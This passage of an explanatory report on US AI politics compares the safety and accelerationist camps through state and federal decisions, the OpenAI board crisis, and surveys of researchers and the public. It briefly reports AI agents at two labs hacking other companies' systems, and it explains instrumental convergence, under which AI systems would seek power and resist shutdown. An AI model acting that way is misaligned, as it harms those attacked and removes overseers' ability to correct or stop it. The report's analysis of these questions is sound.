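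| Moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025 | A ten-year ban on such laws | No ban | The Senate removed the ban, 99 to 1 | Safety camp |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | No state law | A binding law | Newsom signed a milder law than SB 1047 | Safety camp, in part |
| Trump's order against state laws, December 2025 | State laws overridden | States free to regulate | Trump ordered lawsuits, but the laws stayed in force | Accelerationists, in part |
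| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Defeat of the bill | The bill as the legislature passed it | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after weakening it | Safety camp, in part |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No binding rules | Binding rules | Companies made voluntary promises | Accelerationists, mostly |
| Election of a new Congress, November 2026 | Members who would override state laws | Members who would regulate | Democrats won both chambers | Not yet clear |

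### Altman's firing and return

Both camps cite the OpenAI crisis as proof of the other side's power. OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving the public no example. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the two with ties to effective altruism. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president that day.

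Investors and senior staff spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who had said he favored slowing AI down. Within hours Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

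OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return, less than five days after it fired him. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. Altman did not get a board seat until the following March.

Accelerationists emphasize Altman's firing on the Friday, when four directors, two of them close to effective altruism, nearly broke up OpenAI, the leading AI company. Their case got stronger in 2025, when Sutskever testified that the directors had discussed a merger that weekend that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Safety advocates point out that the directors had the legal authority to fire Altman but had to agree to his return on Tuesday, because Microsoft could hire the staff and the staff were willing to go. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about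 to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

The board's firing of Altman may not have been about safety. Shear said the directors hadn't acted over any specific disagreement about safety, and in March 2024 a law firm hired by the new board reached a similar conclusion, blaming a breakdown in trust. Toner later said the reason was Altman's dishonesty, though her examples included him giving inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Accelerationists got the outcome they wanted, so they get the point in the table, but the board might have been just as willing to fire a safety advocate it considered dishonest.

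### Washington against the states

Biden's order of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used. Developers had to tell the government when they were training such a model and share their safety test results. Many in the safety camp also wanted a licensing system, while accelerationists thought that a limit based on computing power punished progress. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still lists the end of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among the administration's achievements. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders the same day, so accelerationists may have needed little influence to end this one.

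California's SB 1047 would have gone much further than Biden did. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor. The state could have sued them over catastrophes such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z opposed the bill, as did some prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that smaller models could be just as dangerous and that the bill ignored how people used the large ones.

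The next year accelerationists tried to stop the states from regulating AI altogether. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a huge budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no. In the Senate, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to cut it to five years, with exceptions for laws that protect children and artists. Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, then decided the exceptions were too weak and moved to remove the whole ban. The Senate voted to remove it, with only Thom Tillis opposed.

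The safety camp doesn't deserve most of the credit for the 99 votes. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the ban, presumably more to protect their own authority than out of concern about superintelligence. But the vote shows that accelerationists couldn't get their main goal through a Congress controlled by their political allies, even with Sacks in the White House.

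Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its author, Scott Wiener, had also written SB 1047, but he left that bill's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and liability for catastrophes out of SB 53. The law includes a duty to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, some protection for whistleblowers, and fines of up to $1 million.

In December Trump acted without Congress, telling the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration disliked. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act the following week. She had first negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The administration then asked Congress for a law overriding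 the states. The proposal had not become law by July 2026, when the policy database behind AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* collected it.

The federal government can also influence states in ways that don't show up in voting records. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, privacy lawyer David Stauss told Bracy that the administration had helped kill AI bills in states such as Utah and Florida. Republicans run both states, and their legislators have more reason to listen to Trump than California's do.

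### The Accord of September 2026

By the summer of 2026 the White House had become less hostile to oversight. In June Trump signed an order that led to voluntary government reviews of new frontier models, and Curi reported that the Commerce Department had since reviewed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the industry for lunch and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his administration's new name for AI.

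In the one-page Accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the companies also said they would work to keep their systems from hacking "in unintended ways". Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

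Dario Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks thought the job was done. The signed text allows both readings because it mentions future "laws or regulations" without proposing any.

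On 3 December the task force met the six companies and set deadlines. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

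The Accord nominally gives safety advocates the outside audits they have sought for years, which California's SB 53 doesn't require. But it carries no legal penalty, which is what accelerationists cared about most. Kupor and other officials argue that audits reported to a company's board still put pressure on the company because of its duties under securities law. If an auditor finds a serious fault in 2027 and a company delays a model because of it, the safety camp will have gained more from the Accord than the table suggests.

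### A Congress that may not be able to legislate

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes bills that would require independent tests of advanced models and clarify when companies are liable for harm. The outgoing Republican Congress declined to pass any such restrictions.

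Trump can veto all of this, and an override requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, or wait for a crisis that changes Republicans' minds. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the veto as an opportunity because any law that gets past it will have to regulate lightly.

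Congressional committees can investigate without the president's signature, and their chairs can issue subpoenas and make executives testify. Senior Democrats already asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in October to report cases of AI tools acting in ways their designers hadn't intended. Anthropic won't be exempt from investigation because it is the safety camp's favorite company.

The Democrats haven't united behind AI safety, though. Schumer's stated priority is electricity bills near data centers. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to curb superintelligence, while Scott Peters, a moderate from California, told Politico that the discussion so far was "pretty devoid of fact". The safety camp has a more receptive audience than before, but it will have to compete for attention with people who have other complaints about AI.

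### Who wins where

Excluding the election, accelerationists came closer to getting their way in five decisions and the safety camp in four. The side that did better varied sharply by place and period.

Appointments predict White House decisions well. Presidents made four of the decisions themselves, and each favored the camp with more allies in the administration. The safety camp won once under Biden, and accelerationists won three times under Trump. The voluntary reviews of 2026 are a partial exception, and Bessent and Wiles, who encouraged them, belong to neither camp.

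Neither camp has gotten Congress to pass the law it wants. Accelerationists need a federal statute to override state laws, and the safety camp needs one to bind companies nationwide. Each camp's efforts have been blocked, either by the other camp or by someone else. The deadlock lets companies go on building, but it also leaves California and New York free to regulate. The safety camp has done best in those two states since 2025, by asking for much less than it had in 2024.

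This fits the complaints of both camps better than the overall score does. While Sacks worked in the White House, he complained mostly about Sacramento, where he had no power, while safety advocates complained about Washington. A state law can affect the whole country, since a company that publishes a safety protocol for California has published it for everyone. But only the federal government controls exports of AI chips, classifies secrets and decides what the military buys, so holding the White House probably gives a camp more power than holding two state capitals.

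### What a tally of decisions misses

The political scientist Robert Dahl used this kind of test in *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. He picked important decisions about schools, urban redevelopment and party nominations, and recorded who proposed each one, who blocked it and who got their way. He found that different people won on different subjects and concluded that no single elite ran the city. The AI decisions suggest something similar, but the method has the same problems here as in Dahl's study.

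The result depends on which decisions go on the list. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Sacks had argued for selling American chips abroad, while much of the safety camp, including Amodei, wanted to keep such chips out of China. Adding that decision would put accelerationists ahead six to four. The same month, Congress left a ban on state AI laws out of its annual defense bill, and adding that too would make the score six to five. Ten decisions are too few for a lead of one to mean much.

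Compromises are harder to score. SB 53 is a victory for the companies compared with SB 1047, because they escaped liability and compulsory audits, but it is a victory for the safety camp compared with having no law. The table uses the comparison with no law, because another veto from Newsom would have left California without one. A reader who thinks the 2024 veto frightened Wiener into writing a weaker bill could fairly give accelerationists part of the credit. A side can also win without having caused the result, as the 17 Republican governors show.

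In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made the most damaging objection to Dahl, arguing that powerful people also win by keeping a subject off the agenda, which leaves no decision for a researcher to record. Neither chamber of Congress has voted on whether companies may build superintelligence. The companies decide when to train a larger model, and accelerationists get their way each time without a contest. If each of those counted as a victory, almost every industry would look overwhelmingly powerful, because almost every industry may make new products until somebody stops it. It makes more sense to count the cases where somebody tried to raise the subject and failed, as Blumenthal did with licensing.

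Some decisions are made out of public view. The government's process for reviewing frontier models is confidential, and in September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favors AI regulation, and its allies asked Trump to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) explains that the process gives the government early access to new systems. The process belongs in the table as a win for the safety camp if officials have used it to get a company to delay or change a model, and as a win for accelerationists if officials have approved everything they saw.

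## What researchers and the public believe

A camp can win decisions with few supporters, so counting supporters is a separate test of which side is the underdog. Accelerationists are a clear minority of the American public. AI researchers were split fairly evenly in 2023 over how fast AI should develop, and the cautious side seems to have gained since. But very few researchers name extinction as their biggest worry, so the safety camp has many more allies on the pace of AI than on its main reason for wanting to slow down.

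### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 percent or more. Sriram Krishnan had asked safety organizations how many of their employees would give a figure below 10 percent. Roughly half to three fifths of the surveyed researchers did, so answers above and below 10 percent are both common in the field.

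Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make researchers "most optimistic for humanity's future". Thirty-five percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. Only 5 percent wanted "much slower" progress, while 16 percent wanted "much faster". The accelerationist position was therefore slightly more popular than the case for slowing down. But 70 percent of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, so some of those who wanted faster progress must also have wanted more safety work.

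Some researchers distrust these results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took an existential-risk point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate its methods. Her team found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but this doesn't rule out that worried people in each group were more likely to respond.

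For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analyzed 4,260 replies. Instead of asking for probabilities, the team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent of answers, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4 percent of answers mentioned existential risk.

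The 3.4 percent somewhat understates how many answers raised the safety camp's concerns, because O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4 percent, and had smaller categories for unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment. All of these together come to at most 10 percent. Even fewer answers, 1 percent, expressed the accelerationists' characteristic worry that progress might slow down or stop.

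The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, perhaps because it is already happening. The first survey is better evidence of whether researchers dismiss the danger (most don't), and the second of what concerns them most.

Researchers were also much more positive about AI than a doomer or a critic of the industry would be. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 54 percent of the London team's respondents expected more benefits than risks, 33 percent expected about the same amount of each, and 9 percent expected more risks. But this optimism didn't always extend to racing to AGI. In a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 77 percent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit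 ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

About half of the London respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5 percent worried about alignment or existential risk, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Both camps therefore seem to recruit from people who take AGI seriously, much as they did on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s.

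These results are already old. The London team finished before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. If opinion has moved that far from the 35 percent who wanted slower progress in 2023, the safety camp is no longer a minority among researchers on this question. But Grace's team asked about AI progress in general, not frontier development, and a researcher might want to slow the largest models while speeding up the use of AI in medicine. Repeating the 2023 question word for word would show how much of the difference comes from a change in opinion.

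A survey's results can depend more on who answers than on what the questions ask. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard whose audience answered a slightly altered version of one of Grace's questions about extinction. Before the talk, the median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend a talk on AI risk aren't typical, and people who answer an emailed survey about it may not be either.

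### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found that their opinions formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than a piece of software, and expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

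The clusters resemble the two camps, but their members agreed on a good deal. Of the respondents, 78 percent said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent said that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 43 percent thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Since 78 and 43 add up to more than 100, at least a fifth of the experts must have held both opinions. That is a sensible position for someone who thinks the danger is real but smaller than the headlines suggest, and neither "doomer" nor "accelerationist" describes it.

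Field also tested whether experts knew the safety camp's ideas, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals. For example, an AI system with the goal of proving theorems and another with the goal of running a factory would both do better if they had more computing power and nobody switched them off. Both therefore have a reason to seek power and resist shutdown, though nobody gave them either goal. Much of the case for catastrophic risk depends on this idea, because it explains how a system could become dangerous without malice.

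Field writes in his paper's summary that only 21 percent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that more had. Of the respondents, 21 percent knew the idea well or fairly well, 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and the rest knew a little. The least familiar respondents were also the least worried, and Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

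The evidence for this explanation is weak, though it will appeal to the safety camp because it implies that opponents would change their minds if they read more. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was 0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Worry may also lead people to read more about AI safety. Field had each respondent read a short passage, and the warnings about AI changed opinions no more clearly than an ordinary magazine article did. A few minutes of reading is a mild treatment, but one would expect at least a small effect if ignorance were the main obstacle.

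Field's sampling method adds to the problem. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent replied. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, but he also wrote to around 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his own LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk, the same program that supported his study. Such researchers know the field's vocabulary and worry about catastrophe, so including them could produce a correlation between the two even if none existed among other experts. There were only about ten of them, too few to say much about safety researchers in general.

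Field's results suggest that the ignorance is mutual. The safety researchers knew less than the others about some standard machine learning techniques, such as Markov random fields, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on each other. Each side can therefore say, with some justification, that its critics haven't studied its subject.

### Staff at the frontier labs

The people who build the most capable models may know the most about them, but nobody seems to have published a representative survey of their opinions. The nearest thing is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026 in which employees of competing labs asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

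thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a count from that evening. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

These figures give only a minimum for support. Some employees may not have heard of the letter on its first day, and others may have agreed with it but not wanted to sign. The gap between companies is also hard to interpret, because signing is easier when the chief executive has already done so. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. The request was also modest. Someone who opposes slowing down today could reasonably want the government to be able to do it later.

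Interviews suggest that lab staff and academics talk about the future quite differently. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 experts about AI systems that improve their successors. Researchers at frontier labs discussed this regularly with colleagues, and their superiors encouraged them to, while academics were consistently skeptical. Lab staff may be better informed because they see models first, or they may have absorbed the beliefs of their workplace, and 25 interviews can't show which explanation is right.

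Academics have another reason to hold back. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of a safety workshop that October, traces their caution to the "AI winters", the periods after researchers had promised too much and damaged the field's reputation. An academic who declines to speculate about superintelligence may think it impossible or may just think speculating is unprofessional. Most surveys of AI researchers reach far more academics than lab staff, so this caution could bias the results toward less alarming answers.

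### What the American public wants

Accelerationists have much less support among the public than among researchers. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64 percent of US adults said that AI is developing "too fast", 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, October 2026). The 27 percent who were content with the current speed match the share of researchers who preferred the current rate in 2023. Almost everyone else in the public sample thought AI was developing too fast, while the other researchers were divided about equally between wanting faster and slower progress.

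About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and similar numbers wanted it to protect workers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) lists these as the public's top priorities. The figure for human control may overstate support for the safety camp, because people can agree with the goal without expecting machines to rebel and without giving anything up. The lower scores may be more informative, because they concern the two arguments that accelerationists in Washington use most. Only about half of adults thought promoting technological innovation was highly important, and slightly fewer thought so about competing with China.

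The public doesn't want everything the safety camp wants. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were hopeful about scientific advances but feared for jobs. Campaigners for stricter testing can therefore claim majority support more easily than campaigners for a ban on superintelligence.

Experts and the public differ more about what AI will do for them than about whether to regulate it. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed the public and 1,013 experts and found that 56 percent of the experts, but only 17 percent of the public, expected AI to affect the United States positively over the next 20 years. Yet O'Donovan and colleagues observe that the experts, despite their greater optimism, shared the public's desire for more regulation. Majorities of both groups worried more that the government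 would regulate too little than that it would go too far.

Their own comparison with British polling shows the same pattern. Thirty-six percent of the British public thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1 percent of the researchers. However, both groups picked the same top three from a list of possible harms (disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime), and the public's fourth choice was worse customer service.

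These polls help test Matthew Adelstein's reply to David Sacks that donors who talk about extinction can't have created distrust based mostly on everyday harms. The British list supports him, though it dates from 2023. The American poll supports him only in part, because by 2026 Americans cared about human control as much as about jobs. The spread of the donors' message could explain that change in emphasis, but so could people seeing AI become more capable. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people where they first heard the idea.

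### Votes against data centers

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

A vote on a data center is more serious than an answer to a pollster because it can stop construction. But opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the results don't show that most voters fear extinction. People can want AI to progress quickly and still not want to pay for the power lines. The towns also weren't a random sample of the country, since a measure usually gets on the ballot only where enough residents are already upset.

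The safety camp may still benefit from local opposition to data centers, because a company that can't find sites will train and run its models more slowly, whatever the neighbors' motives. But the camp could lose these allies quickly. If a developer offered to cover residents' electricity bills and recycle its water, many opponents might reasonably change their vote, while someone who expected AI to kill everyone would find the offer irrelevant. How towns respond to such offers will show how much of the opposition is about AI itself.

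### Whether the camps are tribes

If the camps disagreed mainly about values, new facts wouldn't bring them together, and opinion surveys would settle little. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tested whether values are the main source of disagreement, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview program whose guests include many prominent people in AI. The study came out in December 2025 and was revised in September 2026.

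The researchers used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. They sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. They then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and asked whether one person could consistently hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed and kept the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

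On existential risk, 40.1 percent of the root disagreements were about causes, 25.7 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about present facts, and only 11.1 percent about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good systems defending people against bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control and that a failure would leave no second chance.

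The method can detect a clash of values where there is one. When Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes chatbot companions, said that they reduce loneliness, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was as valuable as human company. Values were more prominent in the arguments about companionship generally, although Koçak and colleagues had too few examples to be confident of the difference.

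The results fit the dispute over delay. Marc Andreessen and the safety camp both want to prevent deaths, but they disagree about whether a pause would prevent them. The two camps' stated arguments concern questions that evidence could help answer, so calling them tribes is misleading because it suggests that each only wants its own side to win.

However, a disagreement about facts can still be tribal. Someone may join a camp because of friends or an employer and then adopt its forecasts, and a transcript would include only the forecasts. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what speakers said, not why they said it. A long interview with a sympathetic host, unlike a quarrel on X, also encourages people to explain themselves. And effective accelerationists who would accept machines replacing humanity have different values from most people, even if few of them appear on podcasts.

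A better test of tribalism is whether people change their minds when the evidence changes. Researchers did so between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Their median date for machines that outperform people at everything moved from 2060 to 2047, according to Grace and colleagues. Yet the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. Neither camp would have wanted both changes, which suggests that most researchers weren't following a party line. The camps' leaders may be less flexible. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements over forecasts could harden into conflicts of identity, in which evidence would matter less.

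Foreign policy specialists also disagree about how widely the ability to build frontier AI will spread. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts about AI in 2035. Forty-six percent expected this ability to stay with a few actors, and 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. The outcome affects which policies make sense, because a government can supervise a handful of companies much more easily than thousands of developers.

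### What people think others believe

People decide whether to speak partly by guessing what others think, but there is little data on those guesses. Grace and colleagues came close to measuring them when they asked 671 researchers how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" came from misunderstanding AI research. Fifty-five percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". But the same survey also asked about a central argument of the safety camp, that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Fifty-four percent said this argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

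Many researchers may therefore attribute worry about AI to confused outsiders when about half of their colleagues share a version of it. The question doesn't prove this, because "people" could mean the general public and the "concerns" could include anything from killer robots to unemployment. In 2025 the organizers of an expert forecasting panel asked members to predict what share of their fellow panelists would say, in 2030, that AI had progressed rapidly. The average guess was 23 percent. But members were predicting what colleagues would think after seeing how AI had developed, so the result doesn't show whether they misjudge each other now.

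A survey could test whether researchers misjudge their colleagues' views by asking them to state their own probability of catastrophe and then guess the median answer in their field. In 2023 the median was 5 percent. If most researchers had guessed 1 percent, the worried ones would have felt more alone than they were, a mistake psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. If their guesses had been accurate, anyone who stayed quiet must have had another reason, such as fear of an employer. Pollsters could also ask Americans how many of their neighbors think AI is developing too fast.

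People often judge their colleagues' beliefs by how they act, so they could easily misjudge what those colleagues believe. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes AI researchers who say, when asked, that AI will soon surpass humans at every cognitive task, but who seem to live as they did before. A colleague who never asked would not know that they believe this.

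## How perceived support decides who speaks

People who think few others share their opinion are somewhat less likely to voice it. The average effect on any one person is small, but it can change how a whole group behaves, because each person who speaks or stays quiet alters what everyone else sees. Most of the research concerns elections, immigration or student life.

### The spiral of silence

The best-known theory began with the 1965 West German election, when the two main parties were level in voting intention but expectations about which would win swung sharply. According to AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence*, the pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann attributed this difference to changes in which opinions seemed popular. In 1974 she published a general account of how this could happen.

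She assumed that people constantly check the news and the conversations around them to see which opinions are gaining support. Most people also fear isolation, so someone who senses that their opinion is losing ground keeps it to themselves. Fewer people then hear it, and it looks rarer than it is. Others who hold it conclude that they are in the minority and go quiet too. Eventually, the opposing opinion can look unanimous even if no one has changed their mind.

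Noelle-Neumann made exceptions for a "hard core" who keep speaking after they have lost and an "avant-garde" who speak before their opinion is popular. Sacks, Clark and most others who argue about AI in public probably belong to one of these groups. If the spiral affects the AI dispute, it mainly affects quieter people, such as engineers, academics and congressional staff.

In her main test, she asked people to imagine a long train journey with a stranger who raises a contentious subject. Those who thought their side was dominant were much more willing to join the conversation. Critics object that an imaginary chat with a stranger has no social consequences, and that people may care more about what their friends think than about national opinion.

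### How strong the effect is

*The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between believing that others share one's political opinion and expressing it. An earlier meta-analysis of 17 studies (Carroll Glynn and colleagues, 1997) found a correlation of about 0.05.

A correlation of 0.10 means perceived support accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in who speaks. At that correlation, if half the people in a group feel supported and half the group speaks, 55 percent of those who feel supported would speak, compared with 45 percent of the others.

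The largest correlation, 0.34, was among people talking to family, friends or neighbors about issues they experience directly. In the same imaginary group, this would mean 67 percent against 33 percent. Perhaps people worry more about losing a friend than about annoying a stranger. The effect could be similarly strong at an AI company where colleagues are also friends, but the finding doesn't cover colleagues. The link was no weaker online than offline.

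These correlations don't prove that feeling outnumbered makes people quiet, since talkative people may assume everyone agrees with them. Experiments can test parts of the theory more directly. Zerback and Fawzi (2016), in *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence?*, found that reading a fairly small number of online comments considerably changed people's estimates of public support for evicting violent immigrants. A few loud accounts on X could plausibly have the same effect on how much support people think there is for a view about AI.

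Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, looked for the effect on Reddit. They asked active members of political communities which side they took on subjects such as abortion, whether most of the community agreed, and how likely they were to post their opinion under their main account. Members said they were likely to post in 47.2 percent of answers when they thought they were in the majority, compared with 27.9 percent when they thought they were in the minority. The gap was widest for affirmative action, and it reversed for drone warfare.

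The 439 answers came from only 58 people, who were predicting their own behavior. But Zhao and colleagues also found a mismatch that doesn't depend on such predictions. In Reddit's main forum for American politics, 74.4 percent of the shared content leaned liberal, but only 58.6 percent of active members did. Self-silencing may be only part of the reason, because some people post more than others. Whatever the cause, anyone who judges opinion about AI by counting posts could be wrong by a similar amount.

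People were more willing to post minority opinions in communities they considered diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more posts. Zhao and colleagues had expected active moderation to help by protecting people from personal attacks.

Social media doesn't seem to offer much of an alternative to people who stay quiet in person. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,801 adults soon after Edward Snowden leaked details of the US government's collection of phone and email records. Hardly any of the people who wouldn't discuss the leaks in person were willing to post about them. People who thought their online followers disagreed with them were also less willing to join a conversation with friends or co-workers.

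### Private doubts and public agreement

Pluralistic ignorance can sustain a norm that most members of a group privately doubt, because each thinks the others accept it. In the classic 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking habits on campus, and how comfortable the average student was. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that simulates such experiments, reconstructs three of their surveys, with a total of 468 students. On average, students rated themselves as less comfortable than they rated the average student, so they must have been misjudging each other. In the third survey, about a ban on beer kegs, students who felt that their views differed from their peers' were less likely to act on their opinions and felt more alienated.

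The same mistake can affect a whole country. Sparkman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. Between 66 and 80 percent supported each of several major climate policies, but 80 to 90 percent underestimated that support. A supporter could easily feel like an underdog despite being in a large majority.

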